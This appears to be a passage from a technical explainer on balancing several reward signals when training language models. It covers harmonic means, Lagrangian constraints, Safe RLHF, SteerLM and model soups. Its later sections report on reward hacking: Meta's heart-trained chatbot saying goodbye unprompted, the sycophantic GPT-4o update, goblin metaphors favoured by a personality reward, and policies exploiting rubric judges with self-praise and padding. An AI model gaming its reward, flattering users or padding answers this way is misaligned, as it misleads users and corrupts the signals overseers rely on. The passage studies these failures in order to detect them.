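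These results don't show that a harmonic mean works better than a sum. None of PERM's main ablations replaces the harmonic mean with an ordinary average. PERM's reward penalises imbalance, but in the PereGRM comparison the training judge gave PERM the least even scores of the three trained methods, with 4.26 for understanding the user and 3.88 for expression. That may be because the test used personalised criteria that were not part of PERM's training. A direct test would train two policies on the same trait scores, one with each rule, and ask people to compare the answers.

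### Balanced outcomes that a weighted sum can't select

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better on one trait without being worse on another. These outcomes form the Pareto frontier, and moving along it means giving up some of one trait for more of another. A developer can adjust the weights to choose a point on the frontier, but some frontiers have points that no choice of weights can reach.

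Hu and colleagues give an empirical example in which the outcomes are trained coding models, scored on correctness (the percentage of programs that pass every test) and speed (the percentage of working programs that run faster than a reference solution). Three models make up the frontier, with correctness and speed scores of 24.1 and 51.4, 14.5 and 60.0, and 4.0 and 67.9. A weighted sum selects the middle model only if one point of correctness is worth between 0.75 and 0.89 points of speed. If its speed score had been 59 instead of 60, no weights would have selected it, although neither of the others would have beaten it on both measures. The exact scores are uncertain because the third and smallest model solved only about nine of the 228 problems, so one program could move its speed score by more than ten points.

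On a chart with accuracy along the bottom and warmth up the side, answer A (1.0 accuracy, 0.25 warmth) sits low on the right, and answer C (0.25 accuracy, 1.0 warmth) sits high on the left. Answer D scores 0.6 on both and sits between them, slightly below the straight line from A to C. The frontier bends inwards at D, which is what "non-convex" means here.

Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The highest-scoring point is the first one this line touches as it moves in from the top right corner. That point is A if accuracy has more weight and C if warmth does. At equal weights, A and C tie at 0.625, ahead of D at 0.6, and no other weights put D first. With the harmonic mean, points with the same score lie on a curve that bends towards the bottom left corner. This curve touches D first, since D scores 0.6 and the other two score 0.4.

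A policy that gives A half the time and C the other half averages 0.625 on both traits, which is better than D's scores. With mixing like this, the frontier of average scores no longer bends inwards. But each user still gets either a correct answer with little warmth or a warm one with little truth. A developer who wants balance within each answer has to apply a rule such as the harmonic mean to each answer's scores before averaging, as PERM does.

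The KL penalty stops the policy from always choosing the highest-scoring answer. Suppose A, C and D start out equally likely and the policy reaches the exact solution given earlier, which multiplies each probability by exp(R/β). With equal weights and β at 0.1, the policy still gives D 28 per cent of the time. With β at 0.01, D's share falls to 4 per cent. Under the harmonic mean with β at 0.1, D's share rises to 79 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on why D scored 0.6 for accuracy. If D leaves out a detail about probability, it may well be the best reply. If D gives the gambler false information, the developer should prefer A, and no rule that treats the two traits equally will reflect that preference.

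## Keeping the balance adjustable: minimum levels and target scores

A developer can set a minimum for accuracy, such as an average score of 0.9, instead of giving it a weight, and then train the policy to be as warm as possible while meeting that minimum. Other methods let her choose the balance after training, either by teaching the policy to aim for requested scores or by training one model per trait and mixing them.

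### A weight that adjusts during training

Let J_w be the average warmth of the policy's answers and J_a their average accuracy. With the usual KL penalty, the problem is to maximise J_w while keeping J_a at or above 0.9. The standard method folds the constraint into the objective, which is then called a Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J_w(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(J_a(\pi)-0.9\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

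For any fixed λ, the policy is maximising warmth plus λ times accuracy, so λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a trait weight. Training alternates between improving the policy and correcting this weight by a step of size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(0.9-J_a)\big)$$

The weight rises while accuracy is too low and falls once accuracy exceeds the minimum.

In the gambler example, answer A scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.25 for warmth, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.75. Only A would pass if every answer had to reach 0.9 for accuracy, but the Lagrangian constrains the average. Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to write A or B, β is 0.1, η is 1, and the policy reaches its optimum after each correction to λ. When λ is zero, the policy writes B more than 99 per cent of the time. The weight λ then rises to 0.40, 0.77 and 1.05, and settles at about 1.28. By then the policy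 writes A 80 per cent of the time, but it still tells one gambler in five, with answer B, that black can't go on much longer. The average accuracy is exactly 0.9.

To rule out B altogether, the developer has to apply the minimum to each answer, for example by discarding answers that score below 0.9, as LaMDA did with its safety scores. If no sampled answer passes, the system has nothing to return. Either kind of minimum needs a score with a fixed level, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scorers don't provide.

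### Constrained RLHF and Safe RLHF

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to prevent reward hacking. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether both replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers averaged several other automatic measures of quality and variety instead of using human judges. Training on either reward alone first raised this average and then lowered it. The best levels for the two rewards together differed from the best levels for each alone because the rewards were correlated.

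They then trained policies to reach those levels while staying as close as possible to the starting model. Requiring the exact levels worked slightly better than setting them as minimums, possibly because the policies trained with minimums overshot on intent. When the target is exact, the multiplier can become negative and push a score down, which would suit a trait like verbosity, where neither extreme is best. Both versions beat fixed weights tuned with the same number of runs. Setting the targets 10 per cent too high or too low made the results worse, so the method depends on knowing the right levels. Finding them required access to the trusted measure.

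*Constrained RLHF* bounded the multipliers with a smooth function. When *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a learned reward model, the bounded multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy had met its constraint. Clipping them between −1 and 1 instead made them respond faster.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a constraint to human judgements of safety. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm, then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when giving a single overall preference.

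The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The safety data trained a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Its loss adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\ell_1 C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\ell_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

Here y₁ is the more harmful of the two answers, and each label ℓ is +1 if crowdworkers marked that answer unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The added terms push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. This makes zero a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe, so a developer can set a limit on cost.

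Dai and colleagues first set the limit for each answer, but replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter version. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters in three rounds, and from the second round they added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from it. The share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges found the answers more helpful. These improvements reflect the new prompts and new labels as well as the adjustable weight.

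A better test of the adjustable weight compares Safe RLHF with training at seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged their results worse than Safe RLHF's. In theory, a fixed weight equal to Safe RLHF's final multiplier has the same optimum, so any advantage must come from how the weight changes during training, or from the best fixed weight not being among the seven tested.

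### What later work found

Later papers keep the constraint but criticize the training procedure. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and less stable than standard RLHF, because the policy and the multiplier change at the same time. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) objects to the memory and computation needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a policy.

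Another problem is that the usual proofs for this kind of training cover the average of all the policies along the way, while a developer deploys the last one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a version that does. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. This still limits only the average, so it could allow one B in five.

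Constraints can also be combined with ordinary weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses fixed weights for the goals that a developer is willing to trade and multipliers for those with a minimum:

$$S=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{tradeable}} w_k R_k+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{constrained}}\lambda_j R_j$$

A developer could therefore set fixed weights for warmth and brevity and let training find the weight for accuracy.

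She could also set the minimum on helpfulness instead of safety. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), the policy chose between two candidate answers to maximise safety, subject to a minimum helpfulness score of −0.647. It began 0.239 below the minimum, ended training within 0.001 of it, and met it on 7,000 test examples, while its safety score also rose. These scores came from learned scorers, so people might not find the chosen answers more helpful.

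All these methods fix the limit during training, so changing it requires retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids this by leaving the model unchanged and applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

### Asking for the scores

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the person using the model request trait scores. It has four steps:

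1. The developer trains a scorer to predict ratings for several traits.
2. The scorer rates a large set of existing answers.
3. The developer fine-tunes a language model on these answers and includes each answer's scores in the input, so that the model learns what an answer with, say, 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity looks like.
4. The model writes new answers to requests for good scores, and the developer uses the best ones for more training.

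Steering a model with target scores requires no trait weights and no reinforcement learning. In the first HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues dropped the method's fourth step because it gained them very little. By default, they requested a score of 4 for each of HelpSteer's five attributes and 0 for creativity, humor and toxicity. In HelpSteer2, they lowered the target scores for complexity and verbosity to 2, because the answers in the new dataset were about three times as long and the lower settings produced better results. The same target score can therefore mean different things in models trained on different data.

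Users can also make requests in words. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained models on labels such as "nontoxic" or "Excellent". In their toxicity test, a model given such labels had an average worst-case toxicity of 0.082, compared with 0.148 for a similar method that used special tokens for reward levels and 0.218 for PPO. The same automated service provided the training signal and the test scores, so the results may look better than they should. When the researchers replaced the fixed labels with free-form comments from a language model, the trained model's summaries were no better than the starting model's.

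### Training towards the requested scores

The original SteerLM learns which answers tend to accompany which scores, but training never checks whether the answer it writes to a request earns the scores requested. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues presented with HelpSteer2, tries to correct this. It first defines an ideal distribution of answers y to a prompt x, given requested scores a, by Bayes' rule:

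$$P(y\mid a,x)\;\propto\;P(a\mid x,y)\;P(y\mid x)$$

The last term is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes the answer, and the term before it is the probability that the answer earns the requested scores. The scorer predicts a single number for each trait, so SteerLM 2.0 converts that number into probabilities. It rescales the prediction to a value r between 0 and 1 and uses a Beta distribution, a standard curve over that range, with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r). The area under each section of the curve is the probability of one whole-number rating. For a predicted rating of 3 out of 4, the curve has a standard deviation of about 0.35 rating points.

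Suppose the gambler's app requests top scores for both accuracy and warmth. These probabilities are invented, but they show how the rule works:

| Answer | Probability from the ordinary model | Probability of earning the scores | Product | Share in the ideal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but curt | 60% | 1% | 0.0060 | 40% |
| Comforting but misleading | 39% | 1% | 0.0039 | 26% |
| Correct and comforting | 1% | 50% | 0.0050 | 34% |

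By Bayes' rule, the desired answer becomes 34 times as likely as before, but the user still gets something else about two times in three. An ideal SteerLM would therefore fail to meet many requests for combinations of traits that the ordinary model rarely produces.

Training can only approximate this ideal. The original SteerLM model generates ten answers to a prompt. Each answer's weight is its product from Bayes' rule divided by the probability that the model would generate it, and the ten weights are rescaled to sum to one. At the start, training makes an answer more likely if its weight is above 0.1 and less likely if it is below. If one in a hundred of the model's answers has the desired combination, only about one prompt in ten will have such an answer among its ten. For the other prompts, the weights still sum to one, so training promotes whichever answer comes closest.

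Rare combinations of scores are also hard to learn from the ratings. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness correlate so closely that the gap between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.43 points. Almost no examples match a target of 4 on one and 1 on the other, so the scorer has had little training in recognising such an answer.

On MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions graded from 1 to 10 by GPT-4 Turbo, SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.28, compared with 7.96 for ordinary fine-tuning and 8.17 for the original SteerLM. Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of each model to test, so the figures are probably somewhat high. On the three other benchmarks, SteerLM 2.0 did no better than ordinary fine-tuning:

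| Method | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

These results also provide little evidence about steering, because Wang and colleagues trained SteerLM 2.0 for only one request, the default scores of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for the other two attributes. They measured whether that request produces good answers but did not report how closely answers match other requests.

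### One model per trait

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train a separate policy for each reward, starting from the same model, and then average the policies' parameters:

$$\theta=\lambda_1\theta_1+\lambda_2\theta_2+\cdots+\lambda_N\theta_N,\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\lambda_k=1$$

Each θ is the full list of numbers that defines one policy, and λ is now that policy's share of the mixture. The result is a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. A developer can change the balance in moments by changing the shares, whereas weighted rewards require a new training run for each balance. With five traits and weights in steps of 0.1, covering every combination would take 1,001 training runs with weighted rewards, compared with five for a soup.

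There is no general reason why averaging two networks should produce a working one. The method requires that a mixture score at least as well on every reward as the same weighted average of the separate policies' scores:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

If one policy scores 1.0 for accuracy and another scores 0.25, the condition requires an equal mixture to score at least 0.625, their average. Rame and colleagues prove that this approximately holds for a simplified type of reward when the policies' parameters stay close together. Starting from the same pretrained model keeps them close. The condition fails for networks trained from scratch, and long or aggressive training could plausibly break it by moving the policies too far apart.

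The condition held in their experiments with a language model of 7 billion parameters on summaries, technical questions, film reviews and general assistance. On summaries, the soups offered about the same range of trade-offs as many separately trained models, slightly worse for news and slightly better for Reddit posts. The two summary rewards measured different goals, completeness and factual accuracy. The reward models for the assistant all judged whether an answer was adequate, so that experiment is a weaker test of traits that conflict. None of the experiments tested warmth.

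A soup has no built-in minimum, but the developer can limit each policy's share. Suppose the accuracy policy averages 1.0 on accuracy and the warmth policy averages 0.25. If the condition holds, keeping the warmth policy's share to 13 per cent or less keeps the soup's average accuracy at 0.9 or above. As with the Lagrangian, this minimum applies only to the average, so individual answers can still score lower.

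### How closely models follow a request

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests steering directly by turning HelpSteer2 into a test with 3,125 possible targets, one for every combination of the five ratings. Its system uses a language model to score the available answers, then picks the one whose scores are closest to the target. Because the system chooses between existing answers, it doesn't have to write one with a rare combination of ratings, but it also can't supply a combination that none of them has.

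Picking the answer closest to the target scores can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the target for the gambler is 0.9 for accuracy and 0.75 for warmth. Answer A is 0.51 away from the target and answer B is 0.40 away, so the system picks B, the misleading answer. If 0.9 were the minimum for accuracy instead, it would have picked A. Adams and colleagues note that the distance can be calculated with more weight on some traits, but then someone has to choose the weights again.

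When models write answers, they follow some requests much better than others. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), which averages results over nine models, asking for a formal tone in the prompt scored 99.2 out of 100 and asking for a serious one scored 98.2, but humour scored 83.9 and an informal tone only 41.5. Two methods that alter the model's internal activations scored 48.1 and 15.4 for the informal tone, and both scored lower than prompting did on humour. The high scores may partly reflect how these models write by default, so a good average over several traits can hide a setting that barely works.

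Getting a model to express a trait to a specific degree is a separate difficulty. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared two ways of setting up to three traits at once in Qwen3-8B, each on a scale from 1 to 7. One was to write the numbers in the prompt, and the other was to steer the model directly. Across 4,200 pairs of outputs, direct steering produced a larger change per step on 30 of 35 measures, according to an LLM judge that the researchers had checked against human ratings. Models may follow "be formal" better than "formality: 2/7". A larger change per step is useful for a slider, but it doesn't mean that the output will match the level requested.

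### Who chooses the balance

With fixed weights or a constraint, the developer chooses for everyone before training ends. Rame and colleagues criticise this for leaving engineers to settle trade-offs that users disagree about. A soup lets the company deploying the model choose a mixture for its own service, for example a warmer one for a companion app than for a tax helper. SteerLM and sliders can let each user choose, or the deployer can set the scores in a hidden part of the prompt.

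Users differ in what they find kind, so it seems reasonable to let them adjust warmth. Accuracy is different, because a user can't tell from a slider what they would lose by turning it down. A developer could offer a setting for warmth and keep a minimum for accuracy, but would have to test that minimum at every warmth setting, because a policy that meets it on average may fall below it at the warmest setting.

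A limit written only in the prompt is also easy to override, since the user's messages enter the model through the same channel. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a model with 3 billion parameters that receives its steering signals through a separate encoder, whose output the conversation text can't change. They report that the model resisted adversarial prompts that defeated prompt or activation steering in comparable open models, and that it steered about as strongly as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. This version of the separate channel has to be present from the start of pretraining, so a developer can't add it to an existing model. The model's 844 signals describe the content and style of text, and a deployer who wanted to hold accuracy at 0.9 would still need a scorer to check the answers.

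## How models game trait scores, and how to notice

Weights, minimum levels and target scores all depend on the scorer's numbers, so they can't help if the policy learns to raise a number without showing more of the trait. Meta has described in detail how this happened with a score for manner when it trained a chatbot to earn heart emojis.

### Meta's reward for hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on these hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more closely linked to users coming back. A new user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5 per cent.

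Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The team collected a million examples and oversampled the rare ones with hearts until they made up 10 per cent. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the chatbot's latest response, and a label for whether that response got a heart. The team then trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to predict the probability of a heart, which they call P[Love].

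P[Love] did well in testing. On 5,000 later conversations, it ranked a message with a heart above one without about 85 per cent of the time. Its scores hardly depended on length (a correlation of 0.10). Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But nobody had trained those versions directly to earn hearts, so this was evidence only that P[Love] could predict hearts for ordinary answers, not for answers written to score highly on it.

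Han and colleagues then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters against three reward models. In every run, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight of P[Love] varied between runs and was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The policy repeatedly wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The team randomly assigned users to the three policies and recorded at least a million prompts for each. The table assumes a baseline of exactly one heart per thousand messages.

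| Weight on P[Love] | Hearts per million | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at the lower weight and 28 per cent at the higher one. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. The team reports that the helpfulness score fell by 4 and 16 per cent, but percentage changes in a Bradley-Terry score mean little because the score has no fixed zero. If the scorer is well calibrated, a rater would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 per cent of the time when it scores 0.25 higher.

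Both policies trained for hearts became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. They also tended to end conversations. In one example, a user says hello to the lower-weight policy, which replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. The higher-weight policy sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user typed gibberish. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only for the higher-weight policy, but the lower-weight policy already showed about 60 per cent of the total increase in "bye" and only a third of the total increase in hearts.

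### Where the goodbyes came from

The cause was in the training data. Users often give a heart as a closing gesture, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. In many of these conversations, the user was probably satisfied and about to leave, which would explain both the goodbye and the heart. A policy can raise its score by saying goodbye, even though this doesn't make the user satisfied.

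The format of the data made this mistake easier, because P[Love] was trained on separate conversations and never on two replies to the same message, one with a goodbye and one without. Han and colleagues tested training on such unpaired data with a public dataset about helpfulness and lost only about 3 per cent in accuracy compared with pairs. The loss may be larger for hearts, because the labels in the public dataset concerned the answers themselves, while a heart on a last message may express thanks for the whole conversation.

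How the team combined the rewards probably contributed too. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. P[Love] scored answers to everyday messages from real users, while the helpfulness model scored answers to instructions and reasoning problems. Training may therefore not have directly penalized an unnecessary goodbye in everyday chat for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding an answer's P[Love] score only when the answer also scores high on helpfulness. In the experiments on brevity, this kind of condition worked better than a lower weight.

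The word "bye" is a symptom and explains very little of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" still got hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would add about 2 per cent to the number of hearts, far less than the actual increase of 28 per cent. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

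P[Love] also predicted hearts fairly accurately. The policies' average P[Love] scores rose by 18 and 33 per cent, and users did give more hearts, though fewer than those increases would suggest. The main flaw was therefore treating a heart as a sign of a good reply. The live test also counted hearts, so it could not reveal that flaw. The team found the goodbyes by reading the conversations and counting words.

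A heart is similar to a kindness rating, but this study did not test kindness ratings directly. A missing heart could mean that the user disliked the reply, felt indifferent, or never uses reactions, whereas paid raters score every answer they see. Written instructions could also tell raters to mark down a goodbye that comes too early. Even so, raters would rightly give many warm farewells high kindness ratings, and a scorer trained on those ratings could learn to reward farewells wherever they appear. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and there is no reason to expect a kindness scorer to do better.

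### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer training data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable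 answers.

A signal can lose influence even if its weight stays the same, as the formula for effective weight shows. If the primary signal is the only reward, its correlation with the total is 1. Adding an unrelated signal with the same weight and spread reduces that correlation to 0.71. If the two signals correlate at −0.5, as they might on prompts where users want to hear something false, the primary signal's correlation with the total falls to 0.5. OpenAI has not disclosed the actual weights or what the primary signal measures. It calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report training a version of the update without the new reward, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem.

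Several checks failed to stop the release. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small live trial seemed to like the model. Such trials track thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and usage, so this one partly measured the same approval that training had just started to reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their hands-on testing did not specifically cover sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

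Sycophancy is harder to detect than the goodbyes at Meta. A program can count "bye", but it can't tell from a phrase such as "you're right" whether the user was right. Detecting sycophancy requires prompts in which the user is mistaken, such as the one from the gambler who thinks red is due.

### A personality reward and its goblins

A smaller incident at OpenAI involved a reward for a style of speech, one of the closest public examples of a reward for a character trait. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be a playful and wise mentor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward meant to encourage this personality also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. When the company compared answers to the same task, the reward tended to be higher for answers with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited.

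Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses. The reward applied only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without them. A developer who rewards extra warmth for a companion app should therefore check whether the same model has also become effusive in unrelated uses, such as answering tax questions.

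### Does scoring several traits make gaming harder?

Scoring several traits should make a reward model harder to game, because an answer that gets an inflated warmth score may not also get an inflated accuracy score. This works best when a low score on one trait can make the whole reward low. In a weighted sum, high scores on other traits can offset the low one. Suppose warmth has a weight of 0.3, and adding a goodbye raises the warmth score by 0.4 without improving the answer. The reward then rises by 0.12 unless the goodbye lowers another score. If the reward is instead the lowest of the scores, the goodbye can raise it only when warmth was the lowest.

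Researchers first tried a related idea with ensembles, in which several reward models judge the same overall quality and the developer combines their scores, for example by averaging. An exploit then has to work on more than one model. Coste and colleagues reported that this helps in *Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization* (2024), and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". WARM, another 2024 approach, averages the models' parameters instead of their scores.

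Ensembles are limited because their members make some of the same mistakes. By the earlier formula for panels of LLM judges, five scorers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent scorers, and adding more at that correlation would never make them equivalent to more than two. Scorers for different traits might share fewer mistakes than copies of one scorer. But if they all learned from the same raters or use the same LLM judge, a confident tone or a long answer could raise several scores at once.

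Rubric-based training is a harder test of whether using many scores protects against gaming. An LLM judge checks each answer against a list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using rubrics with about 26 criteria per prompt. They tried a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions.

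At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share of criteria that all three frontier models rejected, among those for which an answer had just started to earn credit. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent on science. The number of criteria was the same, so the quality of the judge made a large difference.

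Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied a required point, or covered the right topic without making the right claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but the different kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. A second LLM judge might therefore catch fewer mistakes than a developer would hope.

The stronger judge didn't solve the problem either. The three frontier models preferred the trained medical model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when they compared answers without it. On seven-point scales, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The policy had exploited the criteria themselves, much as Meta's policy exploited the meaning of a heart.

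Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics gave too much reward for adding material. About 90 per cent of the weight went to criteria that check whether an answer contains something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent went to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. A longer answer with more claims can meet more of the criteria for included content, and answers did become longer and contain more false claims. This evidence is correlational, but the explanation is plausible. A supportiveness rubric could easily have the same imbalance, because it is simpler to list what a kind reply should contain than to list every way it could be patronising.

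In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

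Dropping about half the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science. The science score still fell about 16 points from its peak, so dropout slowed the gaming but didn't stop it. Each setting had only one training run, so the small gain on medicine is less certain.

Overlapping criteria weaken this defence. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25 per cent of the time. Dropping them together removes the reward for the shortcut half the time, and this improved the gold scores further. If a scorer's helpfulness and correctness ratings are nearly identical, a developer would similarly have to drop both together. Nobody appears to have tested this on a handful of trait scores. Yang and colleagues always kept at least three criteria,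 which would leave at most one or two to drop from a set of four or five traits.

Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's answers vary most. DVAO, described earlier, weights traits on a similar principle. On medical questions, the method they tested had a late gold score of 27.0 per cent, worse than the 28.2 per cent for ordinary training. They suggest that it may concentrate training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

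### Which flaws a policy finds first

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's flaws or when the policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known flaw to an LLM judge so that they could observe when the policy began to exploit it. The judge scored each answer normally, then added 0.5 if it contained a chosen cue. The cues were particular words, a fixed format, praise of the answer itself, and phrases that bless the user, similar to Meta's "sending love". The policy had 4 billion parameters and trained on either medical questions or instruction-following tasks.

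The policy exploited the added flaw in six of the eight runs. On medical questions, the use of blessings rose sharply at step 68, particular words at step 91 and self-praise at step 460. On instruction-following tasks, particular words rose sharply at step 116, the fixed format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478, while blessings never did. The researchers compared these steps with how often each cue appeared in good and bad answers early in training. The odds of self-praise in a good answer were about half its odds in a bad one, while the particular words and blessings were about equally common in both.

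In Wang and colleagues' experiments, cues associated with bad answers took longer to spread. They conclude more broadly that a policy finds a cue sooner when the cue goes together with real success, but their data support only the narrower claim, because none of the cues was much more common in good answers than in bad ones. The normal part of the score held back self-praise for hundreds of steps, which gives some support to scoring several traits. But the policy eventually learned to praise itself, and its score on a medical benchmark ended at 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the flaw.

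The weakest scorer may be the easiest to exploit. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue this for image generation, where developers also combine several reward models, in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. The weakest of their four scorers predicted human preferences only 60 per cent of the time, and the best two 88 per cent. After 400 steps of training against the weakest alone, its score had risen by 7.3 per cent, while the scores from two scorers trained on human preferences had fallen by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent. A second scorer can therefore reveal a problem that the first one misses. The experiment doesn't show which scorer a policy would exploit in a mixture, and results for text may differ.

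On this evidence, scoring more traits can delay gaming, especially when an exploit for one trait lowers the score for another. It protects much less against long answers, confident phrasing and harmless-looking pleasantries, because these raise some scores without lowering the rest.

### Monitoring a training run

Developers can start monitoring before training, using the scorer's data. They can compare highly rated and poorly rated answers for differences in length, common words, exclamation marks, closing phrases and questions to the user. This comparison would have shown Meta that "bye" doubled the chance of a heart. Developers can then add a suspicious phrase to answers where it doesn't belong and see whether the scores rise. OpenAI ran a similar test when it compared answers with and without goblins, but only after the habit had spread.

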